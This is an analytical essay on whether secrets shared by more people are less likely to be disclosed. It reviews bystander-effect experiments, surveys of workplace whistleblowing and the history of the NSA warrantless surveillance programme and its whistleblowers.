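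A simpler explanation is that people feel little duty to report a mere suspicion, so they have little responsibility to pass on to anyone else. *Examination of the relationship of Bystander Effect, Evidence Strength and Perceived Responsibility* describes a 2016 Iranian study in which 126 accountants, auditors and master's students read a scenario about fraud. Strong evidence made them feel more responsible and more likely to report anonymously, which supports the first half of this explanation. Colleagues may also be more useful to someone with weak evidence, because they may have seen something that would confirm it, and this could cancel out any temptation to leave the matter to them.

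An official who holds a signed memo authorizing the phone records programme is like the managers with strong evidence, while a technician who has noticed odd traffic on a server is like those with weak evidence. If the result carries over, sharing the secret widely should discourage the official more than the technician. That would be bad for disclosure, because a journalist or inspector would be more likely to believe the official.

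In an earlier experiment, by contrast, professionals were less likely to report a fraud when only they and the wrongdoer knew about it (Robinson, Robertson and Curtis, 2012, *The Effects of Contextual and Wrongdoing Attributes on Organizational Employees’ Whistleblowing Intentions*). Robinson and colleagues describe whistleblowing as an exception to diffusion of responsibility. Participants were also less willing to report false financial statements than theft, especially when the false amounts were immaterial, and less willing to report a fraud when the wrongdoer knew they were aware of it.

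This last finding may help explain the result about other people knowing. If an employee's boss has seen her reading the false accounts and nobody else has read them, she is the obvious suspect when a report follows. If five colleagues have read them too, he can't be sure who reported him. But if he doesn't know that she has read them, she may be safe even if she is the only one who has.

A whistleblower's protection therefore depends on how many people the wrongdoer thinks know the secret, while her temptation to leave the matter to others depends on how many she thinks know it. These two numbers can differ widely. An agency that logs who opens each file may find that only three people opened a document that was leaked to a newspaper, even though a thousand knew of the programme. The leaker is then one of only three suspects, but may still feel only a thousandth of the responsibility.

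Both results could be right. Robinson and colleagues' participants may have feared the wrongdoer more than Brink and colleagues' managers did, or felt a greater need for coworkers who could back them up. The participants' answers may also have depended on details of the fraud in each experiment, in which case neither result would hold generally.

Neither experiment yields a value for the exponent. Participants rated their own likelihood of reporting, and someone who lowers her rating from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale has not necessarily become a sixth less likely to report. The condition "others know" also doesn't specify how many people know. The experiments therefore bear only on the sign of the exponent, between someone who alone knows and someone who shares the knowledge. Brink and colleagues' result implies a positive exponent when evidence is strong, while Robinson and colleagues'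 implies a negative one.

### Open secrets and access to managers

Many problems that everyone on the front line knows about never reach anyone in charge. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue in *The voice bystander effect* that this is partly because employees feel less obliged to tell a manager about a problem when they believe their colleagues also know about it.

Hussain and colleagues tested this in three studies, the first with 132 employees and their 25 managers at a large electronics company. Employees were less willing to speak up about problems they regarded as open secrets, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). This was a correlation, and it could arise because unreported problems become open secrets. If somebody reports a problem early, managers may fix it before many people hear of it, whereas a problem that nobody wants to raise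 may last long enough to become widely known.

The other two studies were experiments, which avoid that difficulty. In one, 163 business undergraduates worked in a small hierarchy in a laboratory. In the other, 440 American workers in various jobs responded online to a workplace scenario. In both, people whose peers had the same information felt less responsible and were less inclined to speak up.

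The pattern in all three studies held when Hussain and colleagues allowed for how safe people thought it was to speak and whether they thought it would make a difference. Resignation therefore does not seem to explain the results, although people could also keep quiet about an open secret because they reasonably assume that managers have ignored it for years and will go on doing so.

However, most of what employees might tell a manager is not an accusation, and Hussain and colleagues studied ideas, concerns and opinions about work in general. The Institute for PR's summary of the research describes the burden of speaking up as the time, effort and energy it takes to talk to a manager. Someone who suggests a better way to schedule deliveries doesn't need other suspects to hide among or witnesses to back her up. The studies were therefore well suited to detecting whether shared knowledge discourages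 people from speaking up, but poorly suited to detecting whether it emboldens them.

The effect was stronger when an employee's peers had good relationships with the manager, a factor that the games with money leave out. People apparently respond less to how many others know than to how many of them could easily speak up. Similarly, in Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment, people left recovering the stolen money to the one victim who could do it most cheaply.

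If this holds for secrets, someone who knows a secret may be relying on only a few of the others who know it. Suppose 50 people in the agency know about the phone records and two of them meet the director every week. A junior analyst may leave it to those two to report the matter internally and hardly think about the other 47. If those two designed the programme, she can't expect them to object to it, and she may feel almost as responsible as she would in a much smaller group.

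Access to managers matters much less for an external disclosure, since any of the 50 people who know could write to a journalist. It's hard to say in which direction this would change the result. A potential whistleblower might feel that everyone is equally able to act and so rely on all of them, or she might doubt that any particular colleague would dare.

The Institute for PR says that sharing information widely and having strong relationships with managers are normally good practice but may have this unintended drawback. It suggests that managers stress what each employee can contribute that others can't.

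### Rank and the size of the work group

An employee may also keep quiet because she thinks it is not her place to object. In *The More the Merrier*, Oc and Kouchaki (2023) call the sense of being entitled to act "psychological standing". They expected managers to have more of it than other employees, and the difference to be greater in larger groups.

In one of their studies, 377 full-time workers in the United States imagined being in a marketing team with five other people. One of them, Alex, was doing private paid work during office hours and making mistakes that a teammate had to correct. The participant and two colleagues had noticed. Participants who imagined leading the team rated their standing to raise the matter at 6.0 on average, compared with 5.1 for those who imagined being ordinary members. For each additional point of standing, the odds that a participant would tell anyone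 on the team were almost four times as high.

The team was the same size for everyone, so that study could not test the effect of team size. In another study, 228 workers recalled real misconduct they had seen in their own work group during the past year. The groups had 13 members on average. For each extra member, standing fell by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale among non-managers and rose by about the same amount among managers. The gap between managers and non-managers was 0.8 points in smaller groups and 1.9 in larger ones.

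These effects are small for people without rank. Ten extra members would lower an ordinary employee's standing by 0.2 points, which on Oc and Kouchaki's estimates would reduce the odds that she told anyone by about 11%. Between a group of 13 and one of 23, that corresponds to an exponent of 0.2 at most. Apart from this effect through standing, they found no sign that group size affected whether people spoke, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out ten extra members lowering the odds by a third or raising them by almost half.

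The exponent of 0.2 is also based on the size of the whole work group, which Oc and Kouchaki recorded, and most of its members may have known nothing about the misconduct. Many of the acts were minor, such as calling in sick to take a day off. "Breaking silence" included confronting the wrongdoer or mentioning the matter to an uninvolved colleague, and the latter would not normally count as whistleblowing.

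People were also less likely to tell anyone about the wrongdoing the more they liked the wrongdoer. Each additional point of liking reduced the odds of telling by about a quarter.

The finding about rank is more useful than the estimate because older experiments on emergencies had similar results. Oc and Kouchaki cite one by Schwartz and Clausen (1970) in which extra bystanders discouraged only people who tended to deny personal responsibility. In another, by Baumeister and colleagues (1988), people assigned to lead a group were more likely than others to help a victim. So the exponent may be near zero for supervisors and higher for the people under them. The average for the whole agency would then depend on who else learns the secret, since briefing 50 more department heads might not lower the average rate per person as briefing 50 more analysts would.

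This assumes that department heads see the wrongdoing as a threat to their group, as Oc and Kouchaki think managers generally do when a subordinate breaks the rules. But a department head who learns that the director has ordered something illegal is the director's subordinate, and may have signed some of the paperwork.

Oc and Kouchaki also report that people had less standing in companies with written policies for raising concerns. They suggest that a formal procedure may lead employees to expect somebody else to use it. They had not predicted this simple correlation, and after controlling for the other factors, they detected no effect of the policies on whether people spoke up.

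### How close the experiments come to a real secret

Fischer and Gollwitzer sort research on whistleblowing into four methods: asking people what they would do in an imagined case, asking them what they did in a real one, staging wrongdoing and watching how people respond, and having people play a game for money. The experiments with professionals mostly use imagined cases, which are inexpensive and can describe any crime, but people who say they would report do not always do so. Choo and colleagues' game measured what people did, but only money was at stake.

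Staging the wrongdoing can bring an experiment closer to a real decision about reporting. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe a study by Bocchiaro and colleagues (2012) in which an experimenter told participants about a study with traumatic effects and then asked them to recommend it to others as exciting. Participants could report him by putting a complaint form in a mailbox in the laboratory. They had to decide whether to report someone they had just met, who was in the building and whose request they might already have obeyed. However, the only consequence they faced for complaining was a little embarrassment.

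The choice of participants also limits the results. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that many studies of whistleblowing survey students or the employees of one or a few companies, so it is uncertain whether their results apply elsewhere. Hussain and colleagues' work is stronger for using three quite different groups of people. Brink and colleagues' managers and Robinson and colleagues' professionals are better stand-ins for real whistleblowers than students are, but the results of these two studies point in opposite directions.

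None of these experiments measured disclosure to a newspaper or regulator, and none used a group nearly as large as an agency. They also could not threaten participants with dismissal or prison.

Group size probably discourages disclosure more in these games than it would for a serious secret, because speaking up costs only a small sum. As in the experiments on helping, many people were willing to act, which makes it easier to leave the task to someone else. The games also leave out one of the main advantages of a large group, since an insider who risks only a small sum doesn't need to hide among many suspects.

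The players in a laboratory game, however, have no shared past and will probably never meet again. An official may have worked for twenty years with some of the people who share her secret. Any of them could disclose it instead of her, but if she does, she might put their jobs or freedom at risk.

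## Surveys of people who saw wrongdoing at work

Researchers can find out what people do when their own jobs and friendships are at risk by asking employees about wrongdoing they have seen. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, two American management researchers, built a long research programme on this idea in the 1980s. In a typical survey, researchers ask a large sample of employees whether they have recently seen wrongdoing at work and, if so, whether they reported it. They then look for differences between those who did and those who did not.

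Unlike Grimes's three cases, these surveys also cover people who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, including people whose employers were never caught. Their main weakness is that hardly any include a question about how many others knew. Researchers usually have only the size of the work group or organization, which may be only weakly related to the number of people who knew.

*Standing Up or Standing By*, a 2005 review, divides the field into three questions: who blows the whistle, who suffers retaliation, and who succeeds in stopping the wrongdoing. In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, Vadera, Aguilera and Caza (2009) reviewed answers to the first question. Their table of situational factors includes the severity of the wrongdoing, the organization's culture and the support people expect, but not the number of other observers.

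### Whistleblowing as a kind of helping

In 1985, Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a decision by someone who believes she has evidence of wrongdoing, followed by the organization's decision about how to respond. That year, Dozier and Miceli proposed the prosocial model, which became the field's leading theory. In this model, whistleblowers mainly want to help others, usually their organization, but also consider how reporting could hurt them.

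The model's early steps come from research on bystanders. Latané and Darley had described helping in an emergency as a series of decisions: a person has to notice the event, see it as an emergency and feel responsible before choosing what to do. A potential whistleblower likewise has to decide that what she has seen is wrong and that it is up to her to act. The Psychologist describes a later study in which Miceli's team used the model. In that study's account, people who feel responsible, which depends partly on having evidence, weigh the benefit of stopping the wrongdoing against the drawbacks of acting, and coworkers' unwillingness to act suggests that the drawbacks will be serious.

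The number of people who know could affect either step, by making an official feel less responsible or by changing how much support and disapproval she expects. The model therefore does not predict whether the group-size exponent is positive or negative.

Chicago Booth Review reports that Dungan, Young and Waytz analysed answers from more than 42,000 United States government employees and found that moral concerns predicted reporting of wrongdoing better than fear of reprisal or feelings about the employer did. People with strong moral concerns might also be less inclined to leave reporting to others, but the analysis did not test this.

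### Larger work groups and fewer observers

In *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing* (1988), Miceli and Near analysed survey answers from people who had seen wrongdoing in 22 organizations. Those in larger work groups were more likely to have reported it. So were professionals, men, people with long service, and people whose colleagues thought the organization responded well to complaints.

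Not everyone in a work group necessarily knows about the wrongdoing; a group of 40 may contain only two people who saw the false invoices. If everyone did know, the first result would mean a negative exponent, the opposite of a bystander effect. Large groups may also have higher reporting rates because their members are less attached to the wrongdoer or can more easily find somebody to report to, even if nobody thinks about how many others know.

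In *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991) came closer to counting how many people knew. They surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who believed they had seen wrongdoing. The directors were more likely to report to an outside agency, rather than to someone inside the organization, when few other people had observed it.

This result can be consistent with the 1988 one, even though one study associates whistleblowing with large numbers and the other with small ones. The 1988 study measured whether people reported and how big their unit was, while the 1991 result concerns where reports went. Suppose 100 auditors each know of wrongdoing that few others have seen, and 20 of them report it, eight to an outside agency. Another 100 know of wrongdoing that many have seen, and 50 report it, ten to an outside agency. The share of reports that go outside is 40% with few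 observers and 20% with many, but each auditor's chance of reporting outside is 8% with few observers and 10% with many.

The auditors' result is still useful because few surveys cover both other observers and external disclosure. It is some evidence against the idea that people go outside mainly when they can hide among many suspects. An auditor with few fellow observers may go outside because she doubts that managers will believe her, or suspects that they are keeping the matter quiet. However, an audit director who contacts a regulator probably does so under her own name, and has much less need to hide than someone who leaks to a newspaper.

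In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. Whistleblowers were more likely to report wrongdoing outside their organization if it seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. The threats may have driven people to report outside, or they may have silenced people who would otherwise have told a manager, leaving those who reported outside as a larger share of whistleblowers. In *A Word to the Wise*, Miceli, Near and Dworkin favour something like the first explanation. They say threats fail to deter many whistleblowers and encourage some to go to the media.

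### Unit size in the Australian public service

Miceli and colleagues also note that Australian and American surveys find similar rates of wrongdoing and whistleblowing. The main Australian survey covered 7,663 public officials in 118 agencies, and its results appear in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008). In the chapter on who reports, Wortley, Cassematis and Donkin compared 2,116 officials who had seen wrongdoing and reported it with 3,125 who had seen it and not reported it.

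They separated two kinds of reporter. "Role reporters" either learned of the wrongdoing only because somebody officially reported it to them, or were managers reporting people below them. The other 1,497 had no such duty and are closer to what most people mean by whistleblowers. The chapter gives the share of each group who worked in units of under 20 people, which makes it possible to calculate reporting rates by unit size.

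| Size of unit | Role reporters, as a share of all who saw wrongdoing | All reporters, as a share of all who saw wrongdoing | Reporting rate with role reporters left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| 20 or more | 16% | 45% | 34% |

Officials in larger units reported more, as in the 1988 American study. But most of the difference comes from role reporters, who were more common in large units. Without them, the gap is only three percentage points. If the smaller units typically had 10 members and the larger ones 40, the exponent would be about −0.07. Oc and Kouchaki's survey of American workers also gave a figure close to zero, but a positive one.

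These low figures do not show that the number of knowers has no effect. The surveys ask only people who saw something, so they avoid the error of dividing disclosures by total staff. But they use unit size in place of the number of knowers, which tends to push the exponent towards zero. If a unit four times as large has only twice as many knowers, a true exponent of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. If large and small units have the same number of knowers on average, the survey will find no effect of sharing a secret, however strong that effect is.

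Organization size is an even less direct measure of how many people share a secret. Fieger and Rice (2018), in *Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service*, used a 2014 staff census with about 100,000 responses and found that people in small organizations were less likely to report wrongdoing. They link this to a wider pattern in which people who feel like outsiders, such as some staff from non-English-speaking backgrounds, report less than people who are sure of their standing. On that reading, staff in large agencies report more because belonging to one gives them confidence, and the number of people who share a given secret matters little.

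Two other studies, however, found less whistleblowing in larger organizations. Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues cite both in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (2021), their review of 217 studies of what makes people willing to report. They leave Fieger and Rice's result out of their tally of findings on organization size, although the review covers that study. Large organizations differ from small ones in so many ways that a consistent result would be surprising.

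### When somebody else has already reported

The Australian survey asked people who had stayed silent why, and they could give more than one reason. Among the 2,981 who had no official duty to report, the most common reason was that nothing would be done, chosen by 38%. About 24% feared reprisals, and 21% thought they had too little evidence.

Only 11% said that reporting was not their responsibility, the answer closest to diffusion of responsibility. This suggests that few people consciously leave reporting to others. But the students in Darley and Latané's experiment denied that the other listeners had affected them, so diffusion of responsibility could be more common than this figure suggests.

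Another 19% said that somebody else had already reported the wrongdoing. Among the 144 silent officials who had a duty to report, 52% gave this reason. This reason depends directly on other people knowing, but it is quite different from a bystander effect, in which people may leave a victim without help because they wrongly assume that somebody has called an ambulance. An official who knows that a colleague has filed a report may reasonably think that a second one would add nothing.

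This creates a problem for anyone estimating the exponent from a survey. Suppose that each knower would report with a probability of 33% if nobody else had. They learn of the wrongdoing one after another, and as soon as one reports, the rest hear about it and don't bother. Nobody feels any less responsible in a larger group. The rates would nevertheless look like this:

| Knowers | Share of knowers who report | Chance that anyone reports |
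|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% |
| 5 | 17% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 98% |

A researcher who saw only the middle column would calculate an exponent of about 0.5 between one knower and ten. But the last column is the same as if everyone had decided independently, so the fall in the per-person rate does not lower the chance of exposure. Surveys that do not ask about earlier reports will therefore tend to exaggerate how much the presence of other knowers discourages people from reporting. In the Australian data, leaving out people who said someone else had reported raises the reporting rate from 32% to 37%.

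The others' silence is harmless only if the first report works. Suppose an official tells the agency's lawyers about the phone records programme, and they do nothing. Colleagues who have heard about her report may believe the matter is being dealt with and wait for an investigation that nobody has opened. If they learn that the lawyers ignored her, they may join the 38% who think reporting is pointless.

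### Secrets with several wrongdoers

The Australian researchers also asked how many people had taken part in the wrongdoing. This is a partial count of the people who knew about it, covering only those with the most to lose from disclosure.

Wortley and colleagues conclude that people are much less likely to report when there are several wrongdoers. They suggest that group wrongdoing is more likely to be systemic or to involve managers, which makes reporting riskier and less likely to achieve anything. Their figures imply that, overall, 46% of observers reported when there was one wrongdoer and 36% when there were several. Without people who reported as part of their job, the rate falls only slightly, from 34% to 31%. Most of the overall fall therefore comes from supervisors, whose cases often involve a single subordinate.

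### Loyalty to the group

The number of people who know about wrongdoing also doesn't show how they feel about one another. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, argue that the prosocial model wrongly treats an organization as a single group, because employees are often more loyal to their own team or department. They cite a study of midshipmen at the United States Naval Academy in which 30% kept quiet about violations of the honour code out of loyalty to their peers.

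Their theory predicts that a close-knit group will discourage an observer from reporting one of its own members, because she wants to protect him and the group's reputation. The same closeness should encourage her to report someone from another group, because she expects her colleagues to support her against retaliation.

Bergemann and Aven tested this with the 2010 Merit Principles Survey, a United States government survey answered by 42,020 federal employees in 24 departments and agencies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, nearly 3,000 of them knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. People in close-knit groups were less likely to report insiders and more likely to report outsiders. The same pattern appeared in what all respondents said they would do in a hypothetical case.

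The answers about real wrongdoing don't show whether divisions in a team led to reporting or resulted from it. Someone who has reported a teammate may find that the team is no longer friendly, and then describe it as divided. This could produce the result for insiders even if friendship had never stopped anybody from reporting. Bergemann and Aven therefore also ran an experiment, in which nearly 300 people responded to a written scenario, and it supported both halves of the theory. The experiment establishes the order of cause and effect, and the survey shows that the pattern also appears where real jobs are at stake.

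Separate experiments support the half about insiders. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants in total. An earlier meta-analysis had unexpectedly found that people were more willing to report someone close to them. Batolas and his coauthors suspected that it had mixed two kinds of closeness. In their analysis, friendship or a shared group lowered people's willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations, while being near the wrongdoer in rank raised it by 0.34. If half of people would report a stranger, a fall of 0.46 would leave about a third willing to report a friend.

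Batolas and colleagues point out that the two effects tend to cancel out, since people make friends mostly with colleagues of their own rank. They did not test whether a close-knit group makes people more willing to report outsiders, so the evidence for that half of the theory comes from Bergemann and Aven's own data. That half could still explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Of the four studies of group cohesion that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, three found that it made people more willing to report and one found that it made them less willing. Such a split would be expected if some studies asked about wrongdoers inside the group and others about wrongdoers outside it.

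These results also suggest a reason why the average per-person rate might rise as a secret spreads. The first people to learn of wrongdoing are often the wrongdoer's own team. Suppose that each of ten teammates has a 0.2% chance of disclosing in a year, and then 90 people in other departments find out, each with a 1% chance. The average rate rises from 0.2% to 0.92%, which looks like an exponent of −0.66, and the chance of exposure within the year rises from 2% to 60%. The average rises because the newcomers have less reason to be loyal, even though no individual has become more willing to talk.

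The same idea could explain why reporting is more common in larger work groups, if their members are less close. For leaks, however, the relevant group may be the whole agency. A lawyer willing to report the operations department to the inspector general may still see the operations staff as her own people and a journalist as an outsider. Closeness among her fellow lawyers might then encourage her to report internally but not to leak. Bergemann and Aven note that reports to outside authorities are rare and usually follow a failed internal report, so their results mostly concern people who did not go outside the organization.

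### What people say they would do

Finding whistleblowers takes a long time. Oelrich mentions two researchers who needed four years to identify and contact 127. Most researchers therefore ask people to imagine a case. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 117 used hypothetical scenarios, 70 asked for general views about whistleblowing, and only 30 asked about past events.

Hypothetical studies probably overstate how often people report wrongdoing, but this would not affect the exponent much if everybody exaggerated by the same factor. If people say they would report twice as often as they really do, whether they are alone or with others, the ratio between the two rates stays the same. The ratio would be wrong if people misjudged how much the circumstances would influence them.

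Oelrich tested for this by comparing real and hypothetical decisions in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Broadly the same factors mattered in both, but their strength differed. Fear of retaliation had more influence on real decisions than on hypothetical ones, as did compliance measures such as training, a code of conduct and a designated compliance officer. The results were similar in all three countries.

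Oelrich's results suggest the direction in which the scenario experiments may be wrong, although he did not study the effect of other observers. If people who imagine a decision think too little about retaliation, they will also undervalue whatever protects them from it, including a large number of other people who could be suspected of reporting. This may be true of the managers in Brink and colleagues' experiment, who were less likely to report strong evidence of fraud when others knew about it. Facing a real employer, they might have found it more reassuring that others knew. But a real decision would also make them more aware of the risk of hostile colleagues, who are more numerous in a larger group.

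Large organizations also tend to have more compliance staff and training. These influence real decisions more than imagined ones, so reporting rates in large organizations, relative to small ones, may be higher in surveys of real reporting than in scenario studies. Fieger and Rice's census and the 1988 study fit this explanation, but neither tested it. Oelrich also found no sign that rank affected reporting, which is a reason to be cautious about the idea that supervisors are immune to the bystander effect.

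Nicholls and colleagues report that willingness to blow the whistle fell when other people had also seen the wrongdoing, "especially if there were few witnesses". If so, most of the fall may come with the first few other people, as it did among Hillenbrand and colleagues' online workers. But the review cites only one study for the fall and one for the qualification about few witnesses. It cites 19 studies of whether people who feel personally responsible are more willing to report. All 19 found that they are, though one found this only where people could report anonymously. Researchers have thus done far more to test whether feeling responsible makes people more willing to report than whether that feeling weakens as more people know.

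### Whom the surveys leave out

In all of these surveys, the respondents decide what counts as wrongdoing, which affects the exponent. Someone who sees false accounts but concludes from her colleagues' calm that they must be legitimate will answer that she has seen no wrongdoing, so she is left out of the sample. Pluralistic ignorance may silence many people at work, but a survey of observers misses those who conclude that nothing is wrong.

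Suppose a person who sees the accounts alone always recognizes the fraud and has a 40% chance of reporting it. When 20 people see the accounts, half are reassured by the others and don't recognize the fraud, and the rest each have a 40% chance of reporting it. The true reporting rate per person falls to 20%, an exponent of 0.23. The survey includes only the ten who recognized the fraud, so it shows a 40% reporting rate and an exponent of zero.

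Many of the people who remain in the sample are victims. In the Australian survey, 35% of the reporters who had no duty to report said that the wrongdoing was directed at them, compared with 13% of those who stayed silent. Bullying accounted for 24% of what these reporters had seen. Victims have a strong reason to report however many other people know, so including them makes the number of people who know seem less important than it would be for a crime with no victim in the office. The copying of phone records is a crime of that kind, because the people whose privacy the agency is violating are all outside it and don't know about the copying.

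The reports are mostly modest acts. According to Vadera and colleagues, over 78% of those who reported something in the American survey behind the 1988 study told their immediate supervisor. An official who mentioned the phone records to her boss would count as a whistleblower in such a survey, even if he ignored her memo and the copying went on for another ten years.

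## What the record of kept and broken secrets shows

Histories of real secrets show what happened after somebody spoke, which surveys seldom do. A few also record how many people knew. The best-documented case is the surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without warrants and collected telephone records in bulk.

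### Three thousand people with clearance

People needed a special clearance to learn of the programme officially, so the NSA could count them. According to a 2009 draft report by its inspector general, the agency had cleared over 190 people within 30 days, over 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007. Nearly two-thirds worked at the NSA, most of the rest worked at the CIA and FBI, and 60 were in Congress.

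Clearance didn't put people in a good position to judge whether the programme was legal. Some learned only that it existed. The president's order was kept in a safe in the director's office, and most of the operations staff who carried it out could not read it. Even the inspector general, the obvious person to receive an internal report, had no clearance until August 2002.

The secret lasted just over four years, until the New York Times revealed the eavesdropping in December 2005 (article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *James Risen and Eric Lichtblau*). Nearly a dozen current and former officials had talked to the reporters because they worried about the programme's legality and oversight. One source was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called the newspaper from a subway pay phone in 2004. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (2008), the FBI later raided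 his home, and he suffered from depression and went $30,000 into debt.

These figures allow an estimate of the per-person disclosure rate. If the number of cleared people rose steadily between the recorded dates, they had held the secret for a total of about 5,400 person-years when the article appeared. Eleven sources in that time is a rate of about 0.2% per person per year, about 500 times the rate that Grimes estimated for PRISM. Most of the gap arises because he counted the agency's whole payroll and only one disclosure. The 0.2% figure is crude, since the article doesn't say how many of the sources had clearance.

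Other people objected without exposing the programme. After a briefing in 2003, Senator John D. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about his concerns. A complaint from the chief judge of the secret court that handles surveillance warrants helped persuade the administration to suspend parts of the programme in 2004. One of the Times's sources had complained privately to a congressional official, with less success, and said that people "just looked the other way". Internal objections apparently worked better for a judge than for an ordinary official, but the programme continued in secret even after the judge's complaint.

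### Inside and outside channels

*The Untold Story of the NSA Whistleblowers* (Shorrock, 2013) reports that Bill Binney and two NSA colleagues used official channels in 2002, asking the Pentagon to investigate the agency for wasting millions of dollars on Trailblazer, a system for analysing intercepted communications. The agency had chosen Trailblazer over a cheaper system that Binney had helped invent. The three complained about waste, so a researcher counting disclosures of illegal surveillance should probably leave their complaint out. Using official channels did not protect them, and a dozen armed FBI agents later burst into Binney's home, according to Illinois Public Media's *Before Snowden*. Binney believes the aim was to keep him and others quiet.

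Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, objected to the waste and the surveillance. He complained to the agency's leaders, Congress and the Pentagon before he went to the press, according to PRI's *NSA Leaker Thomas Drake on Snowden’s Case* (2013). The Justice Department indicted him on charges that carried up to 35 years in prison. It later dropped the felony charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorized use of a computer, as Scientific American's *Former NSA Whistleblower Sheds Light on the Science of Surveillance* reports. John Crane, the Pentagon official responsible for protecting whistleblowers, became one himself when the process for protecting them failed, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016).

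Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took evidence of surveillance to outsiders. He had worked in a San Francisco building where a device copied passing internet traffic and sent the copy to a locked room that only people with NSA clearance could enter. Klein had no clearance, but he maintained the circuits outside the room and worked with someone who had it. In January 2006 he brought more than a hundred pages of company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He also went to journalists, congressional staff and at least two senators. The foundation used his evidence in two lawsuits, but neither the courts nor Congress ended the surveillance.

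Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents in 2013, and Grimes treated this disclosure as the end of PRISM's secrecy. The six years Grimes counted for PRISM therefore began in about 2007, when the public already knew that the agency had been eavesdropping without warrants. The surveillance came out in parts over eight years. Counting it as one secret that survived several disclosures would give a quite different per-person rate from counting each part as a separate secret that was eventually exposed.

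### Disclosures that nobody acted on

Hagen draws much of his evidence that one leak is often not enough from Grimes's own cases.

The Tuskegee study's doctors published their results in scientific journals, where anyone could read them. Only the men did not know they had syphilis. Citing the historian Susan Reverby, Hagen describes a group of African-American professionals, including Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins, who wrote an editorial denouncing the study and sent it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing happened. Peter Buxtun, who also worked for the Service, took his concerns to managers, who did not take them seriously. He made repeated attempts before the story came out in the press in 1972.

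The study's own published articles made the story impossible to deny once the press took it up. Those articles had been appearing all along, so a lack of evidence does not explain why Jenkins's group failed. The group was ignored even though its members spoke together. An editor may find it easier to set aside an opinion piece than a reporter does to set aside a source, and luck may also have played a large part.

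Most of the known attempts to disclose wrongdoing at the FBI laboratory came from one man, Frederic Whitehurst. His superiors did nothing about his letters, so he went to the Justice Department. He then lost his job and faced attacks on his credibility, and his vindication took ten years. Whistleblower Network News calls him the first successful FBI whistleblower, which suggests that others had tried before him.

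Earlier disclosures about the surveillance programme also produced no result. Cindy Cohn, the foundation's legal director when Klein arrived, recalls that several insiders had already approached the foundation (Cohn, in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’*). None of them would go on the record or hand over documents that a court could use.

Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where Klein, Binney and Drake had failed because he provided proof. This explanation fits Binney and Drake better than Klein, who also had documents. But Klein's diagrams showed the wiring at one company, and were perhaps harder for the public to understand. Hagen also mentions people who confessed to a part in assassinations without changing the official account. These confessions are weaker evidence, since nobody knows whether they were true.

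Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, also argues that a whistleblower usually needs documents as proof. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, he writes that officials will lie to protect a secret and most of the public will give them the benefit of the doubt. He adds that colleagues see copying documents as a worse betrayal than talking. Where few people can get hold of the documents, as with the president's order in the safe, far fewer people may be able to prove the wrongdoing than know of it.

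This matters for the group-size exponent because the record of exposed secrets measures willingness to disclose multiplied by the chance that a disclosure succeeds. If people are more likely to believe an accusation when more colleagues can confirm it, that chance will rise with N and hide a fall in willingness. The table gives an invented example.

| Knowers | Chance that a given one discloses in a year | Chance that a disclosure succeeds | Successful disclosures per knower per year |
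|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

Each person in the larger group is one-tenth as willing to speak, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. A researcher who saw only successful disclosures would find an exponent of 0 and conclude that group size doesn't affect willingness. If larger institutions were better at discrediting people, the researcher would instead overestimate the exponent.

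### Later speakers know about earlier ones

Failed disclosures can influence people who later consider disclosing wrongdoing. Drake told the German broadcaster DW that Snowden had learned from his case. Snowden later said that taking evidence of serious wrongdoing to an inspector general is "often a mistake", while going to the press is risky but at least offers a chance (International Business Times' *Edward Snowden*). Both men were speaking after the event and had reason to defend going to the press. Still, somebody planning such a leak would probably have considered what happened to the last person who complained.

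Drake's prosecution seems to have changed where Snowden took his information, and it may well have silenced others altogether, though nobody can count them. The assumption that people decide independently whether to disclose is hard to believe of an agency whose staff can all read about a colleague's prosecution.

An earlier disclosure can also encourage a later one. Klein had been working near the locked room since 2003, but he did not approach the foundation until five weeks after the Times article appeared. By the foundation's account, the article made him realize that he had seen how the eavesdropping worked and that the president was not telling the truth about it. The article may have helped make him willing to speak, but he had also retired by then, so AT&T could no longer dismiss him, although it did threaten to sue.

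Reporters also connect one source with the next, because after hearing from one official they look for others to confirm the story. The Times's eleven or so sources are therefore unlikely to have each decided separately to expose the programme. If only one person started the disclosure and the rest talked once reporters had the outline, the rate at which people *began* a disclosure was about 0.02% a year, a tenth of the rate at which they talked.

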